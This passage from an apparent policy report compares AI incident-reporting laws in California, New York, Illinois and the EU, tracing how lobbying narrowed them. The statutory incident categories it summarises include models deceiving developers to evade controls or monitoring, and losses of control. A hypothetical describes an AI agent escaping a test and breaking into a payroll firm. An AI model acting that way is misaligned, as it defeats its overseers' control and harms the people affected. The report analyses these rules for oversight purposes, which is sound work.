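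Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the list. It had not been on the July list, and its letter refers to confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which were not in the bill until September, so it was endorsing the narrower text. Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, and warned that without such a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The company had also influenced the bill's scope. The committee's July amendments borrowed a revenue threshold of $100 million from a policy proposal that Anthropic had published that month.

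Five organisations opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which both represent technology companies. Another four opposed it unless Wiener amended it. These included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, whose joint letters are the best record of what industry wanted. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

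### The September bargaining and the signature

Those amendments are dated 5 September, near the end of the legislative session. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the analysis does not identify who requested each cut.

Even less is public about the negotiations between Wiener and the governor's office. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes "a tumultuous year of negotiations". On the day of signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). So the governor's staff helped shape the text, though neither account identifies the changes they requested. Winshell (2025), in *California's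 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The Legislature passed the bill in mid-September. On September 24, Encode AI and Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns on online safety, sent Newsom a letter with 21 other organisations. They argued that lawmakers had failed to act when social media was new and that children had suffered as a result, and they repeatedly reminded him that the bill followed his own experts' report. The letter reuses long passages from one the sponsors had written in July. One passage still describes developers reporting to the Attorney General, although the September amendments had them report to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, instead. By then nobody was bargaining over the wording, and the letter was meant to prevent a second veto.

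StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* notes that the bill would become law without Newsom's signature unless he vetoed it by 12 October. He signed it on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) singled out the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents.

### What developers must report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that firms may try to stay just below either threshold.

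Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

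A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

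The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief. The enacted text, as copied on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later. Wei and Heim recommend a similar short first report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review the developers' reports.

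A large frontier developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, acts on the results, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must follow this framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A system card counts as this report if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but theirs only needs to include basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

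The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models or require developers to report training compute. The 10^26 threshold determines which firms have duties, but a firm that crosses it does not have to notify anybody, so Cal OES may have to work out for itself which developers should be reporting.

### Who sees the reports, and what happens to a firm that withholds

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports. Developers may black out parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

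Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Only staff who need to know may see these summaries. California's public-records law covers neither the summaries nor incident reports, so journalists have no right to obtain them.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Because the law covers only a handful of firms, the agency may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

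The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, publish or send a required document, or follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty.

SB 53 sends reports to an emergency office, Cal OES, and leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General. In July the committee's staff had doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly to an emergency. The split looks a little like the one between NASA, which collects pilots' reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules. But NASA promises to keep pilots' identities from the FAA. Cal OES does not promise to keep a firm's identity from the Attorney General, and SB 53 offers no immunity for reporting promptly. A developer therefore has much less reason than a pilot to volunteer a doubtful case.

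### What disappeared between July and September

The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the law that Newsom signed. The last column lists requests from the trade groups' letters.

| Provision | Bill after the July hearing | Law as signed | Request on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Remove "vague triggers" for reporting |
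| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Remove "vague triggers" for reporting |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Remove "vague triggers" for reporting |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable | None |
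| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Disclose less detail, for security |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | No specific figure, but a 60-day grace period |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make them by regulation | Only the Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Limit the Attorney General's power |
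| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | None; trade groups opposed tests of size |

The change to the definition of an incident probably matters most. If a thief copied the weights of a model that can write cyberattacks, the July bill would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days. The final law does not require a report until somebody is hurt, when it is too late for the state to prepare.

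Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a payroll company and causes $900 million of damage, but nobody is injured. Under the July 2025 draft of the bill, this would have been a reportable loss of control. Under the law, it is probably not reportable because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The same gap affects break-ins like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

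Deception is now the only reportable kind of incident that does not require harm, so the law leaves out most near misses.

The narrower definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. The committee's staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped somebody develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has used the weapon yet, there may have been no harm and so, under a literal reading of the definition, no incident to report. The committee had written the rule in July for a broader definition, and its staff repeated the example in September after the definition had changed.

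The final law also covers fewer kinds of cyberattack. The July bill listed the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The trade groups objected that existing software can do that too, and the final text covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar attack would not meet that part of the definition. This is one of the changes that most clearly match a trade-group letter, along with the exemptions for information that is already public and for cases where a model contributed little to the harm. The September amendments also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections after the trade groups objected to calling them employees.

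In September the trade groups still objected to the 15-day deadline, the quarterly summaries on internal use and the lack of a grace period, but all three objections failed.

Losing public assessments of internal use affects outsiders more than the state. A large developer must still publish how it manages such risks in general, but only Cal OES learns the results of the developer's assessments. In return, the agency gets a regular reporting schedule, whereas the July bill let each developer choose its own.

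The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million is less significant than it looks, because the higher figure applied only to repeat, knowing violations that created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A firm that knowingly hid an incident without creating such a risk would have faced at most $100,000 under the July bill, and now faces up to $1 million. The law also dropped the 30 days that the July bill gave firms to correct a minor first violation. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a tenfold change in the fine barely affected a firm's decision to report.

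Giving up the audits was probably the greater loss. An auditor with access to a developer's records could have found incidents the firm had hidden. Audits were also the most direct way to follow the working group's motto and verify what developers claimed. The letters printed in the committee's analyses contain no request to drop the audits, but commenters on the working group's draft had worried that there were too few qualified auditors.

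### Was it the campaign that won?

The case for crediting the campaign rests largely on its preparation. The three sponsors' bill, SB 53, had already passed the Senate when the working group reported, so Wiener could add a reporting duty within three weeks. Without SB 53, he would have had to find another bill or wait until the next year. The sponsors also supplied arguments in a July letter, written with other groups, that matched the main parts of the bill to passages in the report.

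That does not show that they changed anyone's mind. Newsom credited his experts, and Wiener thanked Newsom. No legislator is on record as switching sides because of a letter, and Newsom had probably settled the terms with Wiener before the coalition appealed to him.

The expert report is a strong rival explanation for the reporting duty, since SB 53 contained no incident reporting until the report appeared. The experts did not originate the idea, which had been in SB 1047 a year earlier, but they made it respectable to a governor who had vetoed it as part of a larger package. The report explains much less about the form the law took. The law requires no independent audits, although the experts had stressed outside assessment, and it uses a revenue threshold of the kind they had advised against.

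Newsom's preferences probably explain more of the narrowing, because the sponsors knew he could veto the bill again. Scope was probably not his main concern. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. More likely, he could accept a law that made firms disclose information but not one that restricted when they could release a model and made them pay heavily if it caused harm. The Center for AI Safety similarly judged before the signing that SB 53 was more likely to survive because it required only transparency and relied on the governor's own working group.

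The trade groups' letters show that industry only partly accepted the law. But Anthropic's support weakened the argument that no serious developer could accept the bill, and CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* describes Meta and OpenAI as seemingly reconciled to the pared-down version. They had little reason to oppose requirements for frameworks and system cards, which leading developers already published. Incident reports and assessments of internal use would have given the state much more new information, but the September amendments cut back both. This fits the view that firms accepted the law mainly where it required little change from them.

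The campaign probably helped get a reporting duty into law in 2025 rather than later, and it may have helped keep the 15-day deadline and the internal-use summaries in some form. The governor and the industry had more influence than the campaign over what developers would have to report. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used California's weaker text as the base for her state's law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

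## What did the New York and Illinois campaigns add?

New York's Legislature passed a reporting bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, almost four weeks before Scott Wiener added incident reports to California's SB 53. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul later got the sponsors to replace much of the text with California's narrower version. In 2026 Illinois adopted nearly the same law and added yearly independent audits.

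### The bill New York's Legislature passed

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assemblymember and former computer engineer, wrote the bill, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the Legislature passed, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

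Developers would have had to report any critical harm they knew of. They would also have had to report four kinds of lesser event, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, leak, misuse or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls;
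- unauthorised use of a model.

The developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the state, even if nobody had been hurt. The weak point was the phrase "demonstrable evidence", because a developer that didn't want to report could have argued that the event provided no such evidence.

The bill also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done in California. It did not require audits, although the California committee's staff wrote in July 2025 that it did.

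Gounardes argued that many big firms had promised to write safety plans but were not legally required to, and that a law would stop them from cutting corners. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, he gave the theft of a dangerous model and dangerous behavior by a model as examples of what firms would have to disclose. In December 2025 more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged.

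The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, both opposed the bill. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that bills like New York's risked breaching the constitutional limit on state laws that burden trade between states. They expected the costs outside the state to far outweigh the benefits within it.

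### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the Legislature has passed it by signing the original text while legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. The technology industry lobbied Hochul before she proposed changes to the RAISE Act, according to Ha (2025), *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. Bores then negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of his own provisions.

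Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the phrase "demonstrable evidence", but the amendments removed most of the early warnings it applied to instead of clarifying it.

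The table compares the bill with the final law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | All frontier developers, but only large ones face penalties |
| Theft or escape of weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
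| Model acting on its own | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Only if loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Failed controls or unauthorised use | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable in itself |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, and 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
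| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public-records law | No exemption for reports | Reports exempt |
| Risks from internal use | No regular reports | Summaries of assessments, normally every three months |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

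Neither of Gounardes's two examples is now reportable in itself, because the amendments adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident.

The 72-hour deadline survived the negotiations, although Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls it one of the most contentious points. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation. But because the definition of an incident now mostly requires harm, the short deadline will mainly help the state learn of disasters sooner.

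The public lost a possible way to get the reports. The original bill would have made companies report incidents to two state bodies, so the Carnegie Endowment (2025) overstated it by saying they would report to the public. Journalists could have requested copies, though the state might have refused on other grounds.

State officials also lost some ways to check on developers. Under the original bill, the Attorney General could have demanded a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out, and asked a court to order the firm to comply. Developers would have had to keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned materially misleading omissions, whereas the law mentions only false or misleading statements and excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

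The Legislature's version of the bill already let firms argue that a third party was responsible for an incident, although Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, credit Hochul with softening liability by adding that defence.

### A register and an office to keep it

The final law has some useful provisions that neither the original bill nor SB 53 contained. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. They must name their main owners and three contacts who can answer the state's questions, and renew the statement at least every two years. The state will publish a list of the firms that have filed, which California does not do.

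The large developers pay the running costs of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that firms including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

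A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would punish firms that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year for a firm with revenue of over $500 million, so the published list may put more pressure on developers than the fine. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

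DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to share incident reports with other government bodies, because it may do so at its discretion. It may also write rules that require developers to report or publish more. Such rules might restore some of what the Legislature gave up, such as a requirement to describe how a firm responded to an incident. It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports of near misses. The law's definition leaves them out, so a developer would have good grounds to challenge such a rule in court.

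Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul's government is now considering a further step: emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced models that act out of control.

### The money spent against Bores

In 2026 Bores ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, and promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress too. He became the top target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The network spent roughly $8 million against Bores, eight times the highest fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

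Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assemblymember, by 35% to 39% (City & State, 2026).

The AI industry's money probably did not decide the race. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million for Bores, according to the news-summary site AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. That figure is uncertain, because the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* puts spending by all AI groups in the race at only about $20 million. Lasher had Nadler's backing, and NOTUS reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent $10 million for him. On AInauten's figures, outside groups spent about as much for Bores as against him or for Lasher. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his victory does not show that voters rejected it. According to Axios' *AI money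 finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the result is also unlikely to scare future candidates away from AI safety.

Newsday (2026) reported before the vote that Bores had warned the spending would deter other legislators. Deterrence is hard to measure because legislators who decide not to write a bill seldom announce it. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies on both sides had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. Still, state legislators who hope to run for Congress have seen that a reporting bill can attract millions of dollars in attack advertising. The heavy spending for Bores by safety-minded groups may reassure them somewhat, but they can't count on that support every time.

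Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the campaign against Bores. The legislature passed the bill in May, while Leading the Future was still running advertisements against him, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, less than two weeks after the primary.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's reporting law, SB 315, passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Two Democrats, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, sponsored it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Meanwhile, one of OpenAI's founders helped pay for the campaign against the author of New York's reporting law.

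The reporting duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow New York's and take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report both to the state's emergency management agency and directly to its Attorney General, who can sue them. Large developers must send the same summaries on internal use and renew their registration every year. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold.

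From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in American law. California's legislators had planned to start audits in 2030 but dropped them from SB 53.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within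 30 days of receiving it.

The audits cover compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor might still find a hidden incident, because a developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor has to check that the developer follows it. But nobody has to certify that a developer reported every incident it should have.

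The reasons Illinois went further than the other two states are not fully documented. Campaigners argued for audits, and the blog anintent relays a remark by Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, that AI companies "grade their own homework". That does not show that his group wrote the clause or changed any votes.

The firms' support was probably more important. This kind of audit mostly checks whether a developer does what it said it would do, and sets no limit on its models' capabilities. The developer chooses the auditor and has until 2028 to prepare. Pritzker had also committed to signing the bill, according to Airia, so the sponsors, unlike Bores, did not have to give up provisions to get the governor's signature.

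### Did one state's success help the next?

The three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. They differ mainly in how soon a developer must report one and to whom.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | If it materialises and causes harm | Same | Same |
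| Loss of control | If it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deception of the developer | Outside tests designed to provoke it, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's success cannot explain the vote. At first, New York influenced California, where the committee's staff cited the New York bill in support of their own amendments.

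SB 53 gave Hochul a text that another governor had accepted. She presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework and "creating a unified benchmark", according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The precedent may have made it easier for her to sign a law at all, but it also made it easier to demand a weaker one, since she could tell Bores that California had accepted less.

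Illinois is the clearest case of existing laws helping a new one pass. WAND reported that Didech told the House his bill's provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California". Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also describes the law as modelled on those two. A legislator could therefore justify most of SB 315 on the grounds that developers would have to do the same things anyway.

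Developers had a similar reason not to fight the Illinois reporting requirement. A firm that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours loses little by sending the same report to Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while asking for a federal law. Their support is consistent with a preference for matching state laws, but it would be stronger evidence if they had said they supported the act because it matched California's law.

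Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. The first view is more accurate for incident reporting. The different deadlines will probably matter little, because a developer that has told New York about an incident on the third day has little reason to keep it from California until the fifteenth day.

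Each state that copies California's definition also makes it harder for campaigners to win a broader one in the next, because firms can object that it would break a common standard. New York and Illinois added shorter deadlines, registers, higher fines for repeat violations and, in Illinois, auditors. Neither state restored the duty to report the theft or escape of model weights before anyone is hurt, a duty New York's Legislature had approved in June 2025.

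## What did campaigners win in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, a year before California's SB 53, and covers much more. Digital rights groups got a public register that will show which public authorities use high-risk AI, but police and migration authorities enter their systems in a section that the public cannot see. Developers of the most capable models must tell the EU about large training runs and serious incidents, as AI safety groups had wanted, but these reports are confidential. The rules on high-risk systems have barely taken effect, and in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them to December 2027 or August 2028.

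An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023.

### The four channels

The Act separates providers, which put an AI system or model on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use it. It classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall in eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, welfare, policing and border control. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots.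 The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who can see the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (Articles 49 and 71) | A provider is about to release a system for an Annex III use, or a public authority is about to use one | Before release or use | EU database run by the Commission | Everyone, except for entries on policing, migration and border control |
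| Serious incident with a high-risk system (Article 73) | The system leads to serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Authorities |
| Notice of training compute (Article 52) | A general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, or its provider learns that it will | Two weeks | Commission | Authorities, though the Commission must publish a list of the models |
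| Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The model is involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities |

### A register that includes public authorities

Local registers already existed when the Commission wrote its proposal. In September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam began publishing lists of the algorithms they used. A month later, the *Automating Society Report 2020* from Berlin-based AlgorithmWatch recommended public registers of automated decision systems across the public sector. American campaigners could similarly point to state and local right-to-know laws before the Bhopal disaster.

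The Commission's 2021 proposal included a public database, but only providers had to make entries. A resident could have learned that a firm sold fraud-detection software to welfare offices, but not whether the local office used it. In November 2021 EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and more than a hundred other organisations asked legislators to make deployers register too, in a joint statement titled *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. The Council accepted this for many public bodies in December 2022, and Parliament did so in June 2023. This is the digital rights groups' clearest gain, because the duty was missing from the proposal and they had asked for it early. They did not win the same duty for private deployers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirm that a deployer which is not a public body, or acting for one, has no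 obligation to register, so a bank or private employer can use a high-risk system without appearing in the database.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each database entry must contain. A provider describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. It must also list the EU countries where the system is available, attach the instructions for use, and state whether the system is still on the market or has been recalled. A public authority links its own entry to the provider's and summarises two assessments of the system's effects, one on fundamental rights and one on data protection. Someone who thinks a welfare office's software has treated them unfairly could check what risks the office had identified before using it. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to search and machine-readable, so researchers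 should be able to analyse it in bulk.

### What police and migration authorities need not show

The 2021 proposal would have put police and migration systems in the public database, without their instructions for use. National governments wanted to exempt these systems from registration. The European Commission's *Article 49* describes the compromise in the final law. Providers and public authorities must register the systems, but in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

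Even the officials who can see the secure section get a shorter entry. A provider of a high-risk system for the police does not have to describe the system's data and operating logic, and a police force does not have to summarise either of its assessments. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and border control in Europe, published *Annex II*, a copy of the registration form that marks the fields not required for these systems. Outsiders can use it to see what information the secure section omits, but not which systems are registered there.

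The digital rights groups opposed this exemption because people stopped by the police or refused asylum have particular reason to challenge a decision and may have less power to do so. When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. As a judgment of the register, that is much more accurate for policing and migration than for welfare or education, where public authorities must tell the public which AI systems they use.

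AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, does not go into the EU database either. Providers register it nationally, and Article 49 does not require countries to publish those entries.

The groups also lost a dispute over which systems count as high-risk. Under the 2021 proposal, every system intended for one of the listed uses counted as high-risk. During the negotiations, legislators added an exemption, now Article 6(3), for systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. In September 2023 more than a hundred organisations asked legislators to remove the exemption, arguing that it would let firms decide whether the law applied to them. Legislators kept it, but required providers to register the systems they had exempted and state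 which condition they relied on, which gave outsiders a way to find doubtful claims. The Commission tried to remove this requirement in 2025.

### Serious incidents with high-risk systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

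- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A two-day power cut may not count as the second kind of incident, because engineers can reverse it, so it may have to be reported only if it also harms people or property. The third kind has no counterpart in the American state laws. If recruitment software rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, for example, its provider may have to report this even though nobody has been injured.

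artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the rule on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the procedure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The outer limit is normally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. It is ten days for a death and two for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law protecting individuals' interests that affects people in several countries. A provider may send an incomplete report first, as Wei and Heim recommend.

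After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, they must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Deployers, such as hospitals and welfare offices, have a separate duty to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents they identify, so the authorities may learn of an incident even if the provider doesn't report it. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

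Negotiators dropped the requirement to report near misses. The Commission's proposal had defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to harm, which would have covered a medical system that recommended a fatal dose, even if a nurse noticed in time. In December 2022 the Council cut the wording about harm that might have happened. Parliament kept it and also shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. On both points the final law is closer to the Council's text. California and New York later lost early warnings in much the same way, but in the EU national governments removed them. The digital rights groups put most of their effort into the register, prohibitions and remedies for people affected by AI, so near misses had fewer outside defenders.

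### The missing guidance

Which incidents developers must report depends largely on how authorities read phrases such as "indirectly leads to". The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a consultation on a draft, which ran from 26 September, eight weeks after that deadline, to 7 November.

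The consultation asked for examples and for comments on how the duty interacts with other reporting rules. Medical device providers, for instance, already have to report injuries under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) said that it wanted to align reporting with the OECD's incident framework where possible, and that the guidance did not cover incidents involving general-purpose models.

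CADE, a project that helps civil-society groups take part in digital policy, urged them to respond to the consultation. CADE's *EU opens consultation on AI incident reporting rules* (2025) argued that without them the rules might protect companies and regulators more than the public, and suggested that they raise accessibility and fairness. The groups' requests are much harder to trace than their demands on the register, and no change to the guidance can be credited to them. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one.

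### Telling the Commission about a training run

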